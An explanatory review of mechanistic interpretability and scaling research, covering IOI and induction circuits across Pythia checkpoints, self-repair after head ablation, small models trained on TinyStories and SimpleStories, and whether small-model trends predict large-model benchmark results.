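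The type of attention may matter more than model size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared IOI, induction and factual-recall circuits at six model sizes from 160M to 7B. The circuits were concentrated in one or two heads in models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share part of their computation, but spread over tens to hundreds of heads in models with standard attention. All Pythia models use standard attention, so their trend in circuit size may not hold for models with grouped-query attention.

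Networks may be doing the same computation even when the circuits researchers extract from them have different edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests this in five Pythia models with 70M to 1.4B parameters. The main task gives a model a sequence of unrelated words, then some other words, then the start of the sequence again, and the model has to continue the sequence. The rule is the same whether the words are common or rare.

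Researchers extracted 75 circuits, covering four bands of word frequency and a mixture, and repeated each extraction three times. The circuits had different edges, and the circuits for rarer words were larger. Someone who compared only the edges might conclude that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

The supposedly specialized edges also helped when the team tested each circuit on the other frequency bands. In every model above 70M parameters, the edges shared by most bands alone achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Extracting a circuit again for the same band also gave different edges. The likely reason is redundancy. If two routes carry the same information, the search can discard either one, and small differences in the prompts determine which.

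To check whether the tests can detect a real difference, the team trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and recalling a memorized answer after another. In the six models that used separate components for the two rules, the same tests found that the circuits differed in function as well as structure.

These results make some of the turnover in Pythia's circuits less meaningful. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that Tigges and colleagues did not test whether the changes in components affected the computation. Some changes between neighbouring checkpoints could come from how the circuits were extracted. The name mover that lost its role is better evidence of a real change, because its score depends mainly on the head's own weights, not on the choice of edges.

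### Equal damage at six sizes

Circuit searches look for the parts that an undamaged network needs, so they can miss parts that respond only when something breaks. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) studies this response, called self-repair, in the fully trained Pythia models from 410M to 12B. Before any damage, all six models chose the right name on at least 99% of IOI prompts. Their average logit differences were also close, between 3.95 and 5.05, and showed no trend with model size.

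The team removed retrieval heads, which attend to the correct name and raise its logit, as name movers do. The ten strongest contribute between about 1.3 and 3.7 logits depending on the model, so removing the same number of heads from each would do unequal damage. The team therefore compared the models at an equal loss of direct contribution, 0.5 logits. The 410M model's score ended about 0.05 logits above normal, while the 12B model's score fell by about 0.38 logits.

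To see where the difference comes from, Gupta and colleagues split the response into parts:

- deficit (D): the direct contribution lost from the damaged heads;
- suppression release (R): the amount by which copy-suppression heads reduce their usual push against the right name;
- backup response (B): the net change in the contributions of all other heads and feed-forward blocks;
- normalization (N): the effect of the network's final rescaling step, which changes when the activations it rescales change;
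- output harm (H): the fall in the final logit difference.

These are related by

H = D − R − B − N

The equation is true by definition, apart from tiny numerical errors. It shows which parts account for the repair but not why they respond as they do. The table gives the results of a second experiment, in which the team aimed for a deficit of about 0.86 logits and tested the models on 2,000 new prompts.

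| Model | Deficit (D) | Suppression release (R) | Backup response (B) | Normalization (N) | Output harm (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.161 | 0.120 | −0.067 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.021 | 0.045 | −0.226 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.752 | 0.028 | −0.027 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.065 | 0.476 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.153 | 0.009 | 0.561 |
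| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.581 |

For the 410M model, the sum is 0.797 − 0.583 − 0.161 − 0.120 = −0.067, so the damaged model preferred the right name slightly more than before. For the 12B model, about two thirds of the deficit remained, since the sum is 0.851 − 0.076 − 0.144 − 0.049 = 0.582, which matches the measured 0.581 apart from rounding.

The three smaller models all repair the damage completely, but in different ways. The 410M relies mostly on suppression release, while the 1B and 1.4B rely almost entirely on backup. Release therefore explains why the 410M is robust, but not why the 2.8B is more fragile than the 1.4B, since the 2.8B has more release. Those two models differ in their backup response, which falls from 0.752 in the 1.4B to 0.180 in the 2.8B. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) leaves the 1B out of comparisons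 across sizes partly because of its unusual shape, but the 1.4B has a more regular shape and shows the same reliance on backup.

The number of retrieval heads also grows with size, from 98 in the 410M model to 389 in the 12B model, but their share of all heads stays between 21% and 28% at every size. This fits the simpler explanation for larger circuits, that larger networks have more heads of every kind.

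The figures for release and backup describe one response to damage, and a network may have others. Gupta and colleagues showed this by holding selected heads at their normal outputs so that they could not react. In the 1B model, holding the backup heads raised the harm only from −0.226 to −0.125, although backup had supplied all the repair. Holding the suppression heads as well raised it to 0.815, slightly more than the deficit. Suppression heads that had hardly reacted before could apparently compensate when the backup heads were held fixed.

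The 12B's small net response also understates its capacity for repair. The other attention heads' contributions rose by only 0.07 logits in total, but preventing the selected heads from reacting increased the harm by 0.30. There are 34 selected heads in the 12B and only one in the 1B. Gupta and colleagues suggest that with so many heads involved, helpful and harmful changes may partly cancel out, but they have not tested this.

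### Why smaller models might suppress more

In the undamaged 410M, copy-suppression heads lower the logit difference by about 1.1, a quarter of its final value. In the 12B, they lower it by about 0.2, or 5%. The 410M therefore has much more suppression to release.

Gupta and colleagues base their explanation on the logit difference at each layer, read as if that layer were the last. In the four smaller models, it rose above its final value and then fell, which they call an overshoot. In the 6.9B and 12B models, it was highest at the output. They hypothesize that smaller models produce too strong a preference for the answer and rely on suppression to correct it, while larger models have less to correct.

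They checked this on training checkpoints of the 410M, 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B models. They left out the 2.8B and 12B models because they could not tell which checkpoint some of the files contained. Within each model, suppression and overshoot broadly rose and fell together. This fits the hypothesis, but a third change during training could cause both.

The smaller models overshoot only when the right name's score is measured against that of the repeated name. When the team compared the right name with the average of all other tokens instead, the average score peaked at the last layer in every model.

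Each row of the table comes from one training run, and the study's error margins cover variation between prompts but not between seeds. PolyPythias, which has ten runs of the 410M model, would allow a better test. If suppression corrects overshoot, runs with more overshoot should usually have more suppression. The same runs would show whether complete repair is typical of that size. To establish whether overshoot causes suppression, researchers would have to continue training from an early checkpoint while limiting the overshoot, and see whether suppression still develops.

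The wider trend also appears in a second suite. Gupta and colleagues simulated rounding the retrieval heads' weights to 4-bit numbers, a common compression method that makes models cheaper to run. The share of the deficit that reached the output rose from 55% in Pythia-410M to 91% in Pythia-12B, with some variation in between, and from 41% in OPT-125M to 98% in OPT-6.7B. A developer who tested this compression only on a small model could underestimate the damage to a large one. However, the simulation leaves the suppression heads intact, while ordinary compression would alter them too.

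### Whether suppression heads help or hurt

In the self-repair study, suppression heads work against the right answer, but Tigges and colleagues found that they help by making the wrong name less likely. Dahiya and Blondin also found a helpful suppression head, which develops late in training and ends Pythia's early preference for the wrong name. All three studies used Pythia and the IOI task but selected heads by different rules.

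| Study | Heads selected | Effect on the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues | Heads that pass a test for copy suppression and whose removal lowers the logit difference | Help |
| Dahiya and Blondin | The head whose replacement lowers the finished model's logit difference most | Helps |
| Gupta and colleagues | The two heads at each size whose weights best fit copy suppression on random tokens | Hurt |

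The first two rules can select only helpful heads, so they show that such heads exist but not that suppression heads usually help. Gupta and colleagues selected heads in finished models without considering their effect on IOI, so the harm they found there is an empirical result. In their checkpoint analysis, however, they kept only heads with a negative contribution, so the suppression is harmful by definition.

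One network can contain both kinds of head. If "Mary" is the right answer, a head that lowers the logit for "Mary" by 1 and the logit for "John" by 0.4 reduces Mary's lead over John by 0.6, while a head with the two numbers swapped increases it by 0.6. Both heads suppress names that have already appeared. The studies also differ in what they measure, since Gupta and colleagues use a head's direct contribution to the output, while Dahiya and Blondin replace the head, which also changes what later parts of the network compute from it.

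The results are therefore compatible, and a small experiment could settle the apparent disagreement. All three studies cover the 410M and 1B models, so a researcher could apply the three selection rules to the final checkpoint of each model, see which heads the resulting lists share, and measure every head's effect in both ways.

The rule for selecting heads also affects how alike the models seem. A search that keeps only helpful heads leaves out the harmful suppression that the 410M relies on for repair. The 410M and 2.8B can therefore show the same main steps in Tigges and colleagues' analysis but respond very differently to damage.

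### Induction heads and function-vector heads

IOI involves one narrow skill, whereas few-shot learning requires a model to work out a task from examples in the prompt, such as ten words each followed by its opposite, and apply it to a new word. Researchers usually explained this ability with induction heads, but others later proposed function-vector heads, whose combined output is a compact code for the task. Adding this code to a prompt without useful examples can make the model perform the task anyway.

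Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, using seven Pythia models from 70M to 6.9B, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. To score a head as a function-vector head, they shuffled the answers among the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task. They then replaced the head's output with its average over intact prompts for the same task:

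score = support for the right answer with the head's output replaced − support without the replacement

The 2% of heads with the highest induction scores and the 2% with the highest function-vector scores had no heads in common in seven of the twelve models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the rest. But in most models, the heads in one group also ranked around the top 5 to 10% on the other score. Removing the highest-scoring induction heads can therefore damage the function-vector mechanism too, which could explain why induction heads seemed so important in earlier experiments.

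To separate the effects of the two kinds of head, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, then removed function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads. They tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads lowered it substantially, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In Pythia-70M, removing either kind had a similar effect.

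The result for the 70M model is weak because 2% of its 48 heads is only about one head. Function-vector scores also don't rise steadily with size, and the highest are in Pythia-1B and 1.4B, which have unusually wide heads for their size. The evidence for a trend towards function-vector heads therefore comes from the removal experiments.

The earlier conclusion about induction heads depended partly on how researchers measured learning from context. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* compared a model's loss at the 500th token of a text with its loss at the 50th. On this measure, Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads matter more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew. Induction heads thus help a model use a long text, but function-vector heads matter more for learning a task from examples.

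The checkpoints suggest how induction heads and function-vector heads are related. In the seven Pythia models, function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000, long after induction heads, and grew stronger until the end of training. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had first been strong induction heads, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction. Unlike the IOI algorithm, which stays stable once formed, the mechanism for few-shot learning keeps changing long after the ability first appears.

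One possible explanation is that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads and give way to a more effective mechanism, although some function-vector heads never had a high induction score. Another is that a head may keep doing induction while taking on other work, which would make its attention less regular and lower its score. But removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does a lot of damage, which is hard to explain if the ability depends on heads that do both.

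Yin and Steinhardt favour the first explanation but call it a conjecture. They suggest testing it by removing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still form. In Pythia, function-vector heads normally appear after about a ninth of the training run, so even a partial rerun of a small model could show whether they form late or not at all.

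## Very small models trained on simplified text

Tracing individual attention heads, as researchers did for the IOI task in Pythia, gets harder as networks grow. Some abilities appear only in large networks when those networks are trained on ordinary web text. Training on simpler text may make these abilities appear in networks small enough to study closely.

Writing coherent English seemed to be beyond small models. GPT-2 small and a GPT-Neo model, each with about 125 million parameters, rarely stay coherent for more than a few words. Eldan and Li (2023) asked in *TinyStories* whether English itself is too hard for small networks or whether web text covers too much. A network trained on Wikipedia, for example, has to learn a huge number of facts along with the grammar. Eldan and Li therefore built a collection of stories that have grammar, plots and simple reasoning but require very little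 knowledge of the world.

### How Eldan and Li made and graded the stories

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories. Repeated requests for a children's story produce very similar results, even on settings that favour variety. Eldan and Li therefore collected about 1,500 words that a child of three or four would know. For each story they drew a random verb, noun and adjective from the list, and asked for random features such as a dialogue or a bad ending. One prompt that required "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient" produced a story about a girl who decorates her room in an ancient house until the roof falls in during a storm. A second version of the collection, TinyStories-Instruct, puts instructions before each story, such as a summary or a list of words to include.

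They trained networks with 1 to 12 layers and widths from 64 to 1,024. For testing, they wrote about 50 story openings, many of which stop mid-sentence, and had each model complete every opening ten times. GPT-4 assessed each completion in words and then graded it out of 10 for grammar, consistency with the opening, and creativity. The table shows the average grades of the eight-layer models. The parameter counts are calculated as 12 × layers × width².

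| Width | Parameters outside the embedding tables | Loss | Grammar | Consistency | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.4 million | 2.08 | 6.14 | 4.45 | 4.68 |
| 128 | 1.6 million | 1.65 | 7.23 | 7.10 | 5.97 |
| 256 | 6.3 million | 1.38 | 7.72 | 8.02 | 6.54 |
| 512 | 25 million | 1.20 | 8.34 | 8.95 | 6.85 |
| 768 | 57 million | 1.18 | 8.62 | 9.34 | 7.02 |
| 1,024 | 101 million | 1.20 | 8.25 | 8.92 | 7.13 |

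GPT-2 large scored 6.43 for grammar and 6.04 for consistency, so the model of width 128 scored higher with about 1/450 as many parameters. GPT-4's completions scored 8.75, 9.93 and 8.21. The best small models come close to GPT-4 on grammar but are well behind on creativity.

### Width, depth and size

Eldan and Li conclude that consistency emerges when the width rises from 64 to 128. In the eight-layer models, consistency does rise sharply between those widths, but doubling the width also quadruples the number of parameters. Their full results include several pairs of models with equal parameter counts and different shapes, which separate the effect of width from the effect of parameter count.

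| Parameters outside the embedding tables | Shape | Loss | Grammar | Consistency | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 8 layers, width 64 | 2.08 | 6.14 | 4.45 | 4.34 |
| 0.4 million | 2 layers, width 128 | 1.92 | 6.43 | 4.75 | 5.23 |
| 6.3 million | 8 layers, width 256 | 1.38 | 7.72 | 8.02 | 7.92 |
| 6.3 million | 2 layers, width 512 | 1.39 | 7.72 | 7.90 | 7.76 |
| 12.6 million | 4 layers, width 512 | 1.27 | 8.35 | 8.50 | 8.34 |
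| 12.6 million | 1 layer, width 1,024 | 1.49 | 7.77 | 7.47 | 6.09 |

A two-layer model of width 128 is hardly more consistent than an eight-layer model of width 64. A four-layer model of width 128, which has twice the parameters, gets a consistency grade of 6.60. Consistency therefore seems to depend more on size than on width. Among models with at least two layers, shape makes little difference to most grades. The one-layer model does worse on everything, with by far the largest gap on following instructions. Induction heads need two layers, and the same limit may apply here.

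Across all these shapes, consistency follows the loss closely. A one-layer model of width 768 has a loss of 1.54 and a consistency grade of 7.25, both between those of two deeper models, which have losses of 1.60 and 1.47 and grades of 7.20 and 7.76. This fits Du and colleagues' claim that loss determines ability. Grades for following instructions fit it less well. The one-layer model of width 1,024 got 6.09, while a two-layer model with a worse loss of 1.60 got 7.23. However, the instruction grades come from separate models trained on TinyStories-Instruct, so these losses are only a rough guide to those grades.

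Eldan and Li also report that knowledge of facts depends more on width and keeping track of the context more on depth. They base this on nine factual prompts and six context prompts, with one model for each combination of width and depth. Differences between so few answers can't support a general rule. When asked which language people speak in France, for example, a model with 8.3 million parameters answered French and one with 28 million answered English.

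### The missing axis

During training, grammar grades levelled off before the grades for consistency and creativity. Eldan and Li plotted this for models of several depths, but they list only finished models as released. The released TinyStories models therefore allow comparisons across sizes but not across stages of training. This rules out the two uses of checkpoints that *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes, which are explaining how a mechanism forms and using its changes over time to decide between competing explanations of a finished model.

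Filling the gap with the successor collection, SimpleStories, would take little compute. In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) trained five models with 1.25 to 35 million parameters. They don't mention intermediate checkpoints, but they published the training code, and each model takes at most 12 hours to train on one A100 processor. Training ten seeds at all five sizes would take at most 600 A100-hours, compared with more than half a million for the Pythia project.

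SimpleStories aimed mainly for more varied text than TinyStories. It reports that 59% of the stories in TinyStories contain the phrase "once upon a time". GPT-4o-mini wrote each SimpleStories story from a given theme, topic, style and narrative device, with the first letter and part of speech of the opening word also fixed. The most common four-word phrase in SimpleStories, "took a deep breath", occurs in 7.5% of the stories.

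GPT-4o-mini also generally gave higher grades to stories from the SimpleStories models than to those from TinyStories-33M. The main reason may be the new models' smaller vocabulary (4,096 tokens instead of 50,257) rather than the better training text. When Finke and colleagues trained the largest SimpleStories model with GPT-2's tokenizer instead, its scores fell by 26.7 points out of 100 for coherence and 27.5 for quality. They did not train a TinyStories model with its own small vocabulary, so how much the text contributed is unknown.

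The sizes in the two families' model names are also misleading to compare, because only the SimpleStories sizes include the full embedding table. With that table included, TinyStories-33M has 68 million parameters.

### Simpler text from the web

Larger language models generated both story collections, which contain only stories. Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models*, filtered existing text instead. They took a vocabulary of about 21,000 words from transcripts of adults talking to children. From a large web and book corpus, they kept passages with at most 1.5% of their words outside this vocabulary. This left 22 billion tokens, about half of them from books. They trained models of 100 and 165 million parameters on this text and compared them with Pythia on eight benchmarks filtered by the same vocabulary.

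Without examples in the prompt, the 165M model averaged 0.64 and Pythia-1B 0.62. Muckatira and colleagues conclude that simpler language lets a model match one six times larger. But the 165M model's lead depends on a single benchmark, RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The 165M model scored 0.79 on it and Pythia-1B scored 0.50, no better than guessing. Without RTE, Pythia-1B has the higher average, 0.63 to 0.62. The 165M model also scored lower than Pythia-160M, 0.76 to 0.80, on BLiMP, a grammar test that pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one.

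Training on simpler text did not produce few-shot learning at this size. With one to four worked examples in the prompt, the 165M model's average score fell from 0.62 to between 0.54 and 0.56. Pythia-1B hardly gained from examples, so few-shot learning may only appear in larger models of both kinds.

### The argument for transfer

The case for studying large networks through very small ones has three premises:

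1. The ability in the small network is the same as the one in the large network.
2. Simple text removes only difficulty that is irrelevant to that ability.
3. The size a network needs depends on how difficult its text is relative to its capacity.

If all three hold, models trained on simple text develop the ability at a smaller size, and what researchers learn about it in those models also applies to larger networks.

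### Whether it is the same ability

Eldan and Li distinguish three ways a model could write a plausible story by filling in a template: copying a whole story, changing the names in one, and reusing an abstract plot with new details. They cut 100 training stories after about 40% of their length and had models write new endings. The endings differed greatly from the originals, and most of their four- and five-word sequences occurred nowhere in the training data. This rules out copying and changing names, but Eldan and Li acknowledge that they can't rule out reused plots.

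The repetition in TinyStories also affects the weights of networks trained on it. Finke and colleagues trained one-layer networks whose weights directly show which tokens make which next tokens more likely. In the TinyStories network, the strongest link was from the start of a story to "once". Someone studying this network might mistake a peculiarity of the dataset for a general property of language models.

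Defenders can reply that researchers can test whether a model relies on templates by leaving some combinations out of the training text. Eldan and Li trained a model on stories whose instructions never included both a summary and a word list. The model could still follow instructions that included both, though Eldan and Li show only one example. The more varied text of SimpleStories also weakens the objection but doesn't remove it.

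Another reason to doubt the grades is that GPT-4 helped write the stories and then judged the models that imitate them. GPT-2 was trained on web pages and often switches to another genre. Given an opening about a talking pumpkin, GPT-2 XL continued with what reads like an interview with a sportsman. That continuation deserves a low grade for consistency, but the grade doesn't show that the model can't keep track of a story. The grades correlate closely with loss, which gives them some support because loss is calculated without a judge. But models tested on the kind of text they were trained on still have an advantage.

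A small network and a large one may learn the same ability differently, so studying only the small one could miss part of how the large one learns. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained two networks on artificial patterns such as ABA and ABB, where each letter can stand for any item. The network with 85.9 million parameters went through an early phase that the paper calls statistical before it showed signs of a general rule. The network with 0.53 million parameters seemed to go straight to the rule, but it took more steps to reach it than the larger network took to solve the task.

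Even models of the same size can perform similarly but work differently. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) used TinyStories to study networks that make each prediction through a set of learned prototypes, which researchers can trace to similar passages in the training text. Changing the number of prototypes and how many are active at once made the prototypes much more specific but hardly changed the loss.

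Very small models lack some abilities entirely. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) studied TinyStories models with five layers of width 256. Their neurons respond to surface grammar, the states of characters and simple storytelling conventions. According to the paper, abstract reasoning, world knowledge and long-range dependencies are beyond models of this size. Better methods for finding features would not help when a feature is absent from both the text and the network.

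The best reply is to develop an explanation using the small models and then test it on a larger network, as *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) does. It derives an approximation of the gradients through which a network learns which tokens belong together. The TinyStories experiments use only the 3,000 most common words and sequences of 201 tokens, which makes it feasible to compute the predicted weights and compare them with the learned ones. A second set of experiments examines Pythia on ordinary web text. The claim about larger networks then rests on the test in Pythia, so it does not require assuming that the two abilities are the same.

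### Whether simple text removes only irrelevant difficulty

TinyStories differs from web text in vocabulary, sentence structure, subject matter and repetitiveness at once. Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, changed only the wording. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite 2 billion tokens of educational web pages in simpler language, paragraph by paragraph, and trained models of six sizes on the original and simplified versions. They then tested the models on grammar, using BLiMP, and on entity tracking, which requires following what happens to the things in a text. Guessing gives 50% on BLiMP and 20% on entity tracking.

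| Size | BLiMP, original text | BLiMP, simplified text | Entity tracking, original text | Entity tracking, simplified text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28M | 67.8% | 66.9% | 16.2% | 18.8% |
| 58M | 69.7% | 70.7% | 26.4% | 18.4% |
| 79M | 70.7% | 70.4% | 28.9% | 20.7% |
| 124M | 71.6% | 71.3% | 25.1% | 21.8% |
| 256M | 72.4% | 72.5% | 29.7% | 22.6% |
| 500M | 72.2% | 72.6% | 20.8% | 22.1% |

Simplifying the training text made almost no difference to grammar scores at any model size. On entity tracking, models trained on the original text scored clearly above chance from 58M parameters, while those trained on the simplified text never scored more than 3 points above chance. Simplification may have removed the details that models learn entity tracking from. In one of the paper's examples, the simplified version leaves out that the writer was sitting in an office. Such details matter for keeping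 track of who is where, but not for grammar.

Each combination of size and text has only one pretraining run, and the entity scores are irregular, as the drop from 29.7% to 20.8% at the largest size shows. The models also trained on separate paragraphs, so they got little training on tracking anything over a long passage. The BLiMP scores are much more regular and are good evidence that easier sentences alone don't let a smaller network learn grammar.

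This result is consistent with Eldan and Li's explanation, which was the breadth of web text rather than its difficult sentences. Velasco and Roque deliberately kept the subject matter the same. A fair test of that explanation would keep adult vocabulary and sentence structure but restrict the text to a few subjects.

### Whether the size needed depends on difficulty

Overall loss supports this premise. Muckatira and colleagues also trained matched models on filtered and unfiltered text, with 2.1 billion tokens each. From the smallest model to the largest, perplexity fell from 92 to 20.6 on the filtered text, a drop in loss of 1.50, and from 193 to 29 on the unfiltered text, a drop of 1.90. Velasco and Roque likewise found that shrinking a model raised perplexity less on simplified text.

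But a small network may have a low loss on simple text because the text is predictable, not because it has acquired a particular ability sooner. Velasco and Roque's models had nearly the same grammar scores on both texts despite this difference in perplexity. Speech addressed to children doesn't reliably help models learn grammar either, as the title of *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025) states.

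"Difficulty" is therefore too vague. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Readability ≠ Learnability*, separate how easily people can read a text from how easily a network can learn from it. TinyStories is both very readable and very repetitive, and either property could explain why such small models do well on it. The country comparisons of Chan and colleagues suggest another factor, which is how much direct evidence the text contains for a particular ability. Their small networks learned the task once a tiny share of the text stated the answers outright, even though the rest was no simpler than before.

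The premise is more plausible when narrowed to the claim that a smaller network can learn an ability if its training text demonstrates that ability more often and more clearly. Simplifying the text helps when it makes the demonstrations more frequent and clearer, but can do harm when it removes them.

### One ability on two kinds of text

The same dependence on size would mean that the curve for web text is a shifted copy of the curve for simple text. If s(N) is the score of a model with N parameters, then

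s_web(N) = s_simple(N / k)

for every N, with one constant k. If k were 100, every web model would score the same as a simple-text model a hundredth of its size, and a researcher could use the small curve to predict the large one.

Eldan and Li used the same method to grade their own models and three sizes of GPT-2, which was trained on web pages. The consistency grades allow a rough test.

| Training text | Parameters outside the embedding tables | Consistency |
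|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.2 million | 3.77 |
| TinyStories | 0.4 million | 4.45 |
| TinyStories | 0.8 million | 6.60 |
| TinyStories | 1.6 million | 7.10 |
| Web pages | 85 million | 4.32 |
| Web pages | 302 million | 5.34 |
| Web pages | 708 million | 6.04 |

By interpolation, the smallest GPT-2 matches a TinyStories model with about 0.35 million parameters, and the largest matches one with about 0.64 million, so k is about 250 for the smallest GPT-2 and 1,100 for the largest. Doubling the size of the TinyStories models raised their grade from 4.45 to 6.60, while GPT-2 gained less than that from an eightfold increase. Training on simple text greatly reduced the size needed for a given grade, but grade also depended on size differently in the two families.

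Part of the mismatch may come from the test, which favours models that know the genre. The IOI task would be fairer because it needs no judge and works with simple words, as in "Tom and Lily went to the park. Tom gave a ball to". *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) suggests that TinyStories suits the study of simple circuits, such as the one for IOI, but not intricate ones. A researcher could give the same prompts to the five SimpleStories models and to the Pythia models from 14M to 410M, and compare the logit differences. In Pythia, the fully trained 70M model fails the task and the 160M model solves it, so the simple-text models should show the same change between two much smaller sizes.

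A matching curve would show only that the scores are similar. To compare the mechanisms, the researcher would retrain the SimpleStories models with frequent checkpoints and look for two features known from Pythia: the early preference for the repeated name and the three steps of the finished IOI circuit. If the scores matched but the steps did not, the small models could help predict when the ability appears but not explain how a larger model does it.

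## What a trend across a suite says about a larger model

Suppose an effect grows steadily from Pythia-70M to Pythia-12B. Expecting it to be stronger still in a model of several hundred billion parameters relies on three premises:

1. Inside the suite, the effect varies regularly with size and training.
2. The larger model differs from the suite's models only in scale.
3. No threshold lies between the suite's largest model and the larger one.

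If all three hold, the effect should continue along the same trend. Researchers can test the argument by fitting the trend on smaller models, predicting the result for a held-out large model, and then measuring it.

Such tests work better for some predictions than for others. A benchmark score averages over hundreds or thousands of questions, so chance errors on single questions largely cancel. To rank two models, a researcher only has to predict which one will do better. It is harder to predict whether a model will repeat a particular passage of its training text, because there is nothing to average over. Predicting a mechanism means naming the steps and components that will produce a behaviour.

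### Benchmark scores

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used 16 small models to predict the scores of two OLMo 2 models, a 7B trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13B trained on 5 trillion. They trained small models at four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and trained each size with 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. Training all 16 took less than 1% of the compute used for the two large models.

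The method has two steps, with separate constants for each benchmark:

1. Predict the task loss L from size and training tokens, with a formula of the same form as the one Hoffmann and colleagues used for overall loss. The task loss is the negative log probability of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes.
2. Convert the task loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve: Acc(L) = b + a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))).

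The first step uses only measurements from the end of each of the 16 runs. The second also uses about 1,400 measurements from checkpoints, because models of all four sizes fell on roughly the same curve throughout training.

| Benchmark | Subject | Error for the 7B (points) | Error for the 13B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | 0.8 | 0.9 |
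| HellaSwag | Likely continuations of a scene | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa | Social situations | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | General common sense | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | School science | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The average error was about 4 points at both sizes. The method did worst on the two ARC tests, where it predicted too high a task loss and therefore too low an accuracy. Replacing the task loss with the loss on general web text cut the ARC errors to 2.5 points or less, but more than doubled those on HellaSwag. A developer couldn't pick the better version for each benchmark in advance, because that would require knowing the large model's results.

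The small models also have to be large enough to give accurate predictions. When they used 0.1% of the 7B's compute instead of 3.2%, the error in the predicted MMLU score rose from 1.3% of the score to about 12%. The same 16 models predicted the scores of the 32B OLMo 2 model, which is about 25 times larger than the largest of them, to within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa. Across all the benchmarks, errors were higher for the 32B than for the 7B and 13B.

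### Which of two datasets is better

Developers often need only a ranking, for example to choose between two training corpora. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how often results from small models identify the better corpus. They trained 1,050 models, covering 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. For each of the 300 pairs of corpora, they checked whether the corpus that gave the better small model also gave the better 1B model, with the 1B results averaged over three seeds.

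Models with 150 million parameters picked the better of two training corpora in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Every model was trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so a 150M run takes only about 2% of the compute of a 1B run. The other 20% would be about 60 wrong choices out of 300. Some of these matter little because the two corpora are nearly equally good. Even among 1B models trained on the same corpus, scores on most tasks can vary between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 points.

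Ranking the corpora at one small size fails if one corpus overtakes another as models grow. Fitting a curve across several sizes could in principle predict this, but none of the eight curve-fitting methods that Magnusson and colleagues tried led to better decisions than ranking at one size for the same compute. The fitted curves often cross, but real crossings are hard to tell from noise.

The choice of score mattered more. On two programming tests, small models almost never produce a correct program, so their accuracy barely separates one corpus from another. Scoring the small models by the probability they gave to the correct answer instead raised the share of right choices between corpora from near chance to about 80%, even with the 1B models still judged by accuracy. The same change did not help on two mathematics tests.

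### Irregular trends and noisy tests

The assumption that an effect varies regularly within the suite often fails for individual benchmarks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had compared accuracy with loss on held-out text. As loss fell, accuracy followed a simple, predictable curve on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, accuracy got worse, changed direction, jumped, varied erratically or showed no trend.

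The 39% figure is the share of tasks with a close fit, not the share of correct predictions about held-out larger models. Even when the fit is good, the trend may change beyond the largest model tested, and a rough prediction may still be possible for a task with a poor fit.

Some of the irregularity comes from how researchers test models. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one group of models but followed a clean trend in another, which researchers had tested with a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in a group of models whose losses were too similar to reveal one. On a third task, one training corpus looked better than another when researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

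Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, offer a way to find the benchmarks that support predictions. They define

- signal: the gap between the highest and lowest scores among comparable models, divided by the average score;
- noise: the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints, also divided by its average.

Suppose models average 50% on two tests. On the first, their scores range from 48% to 52%, and a single model's score varies between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Dividing the range and the standard deviation by the average gives a signal of 0.08 and noise of 0.004, a ratio of 20. On the second test, scores range from 40% to 60%, but the standard deviation is 4 points, so the ratio is only 5. The first test is better for ranking models, although their scores on it are closer together.

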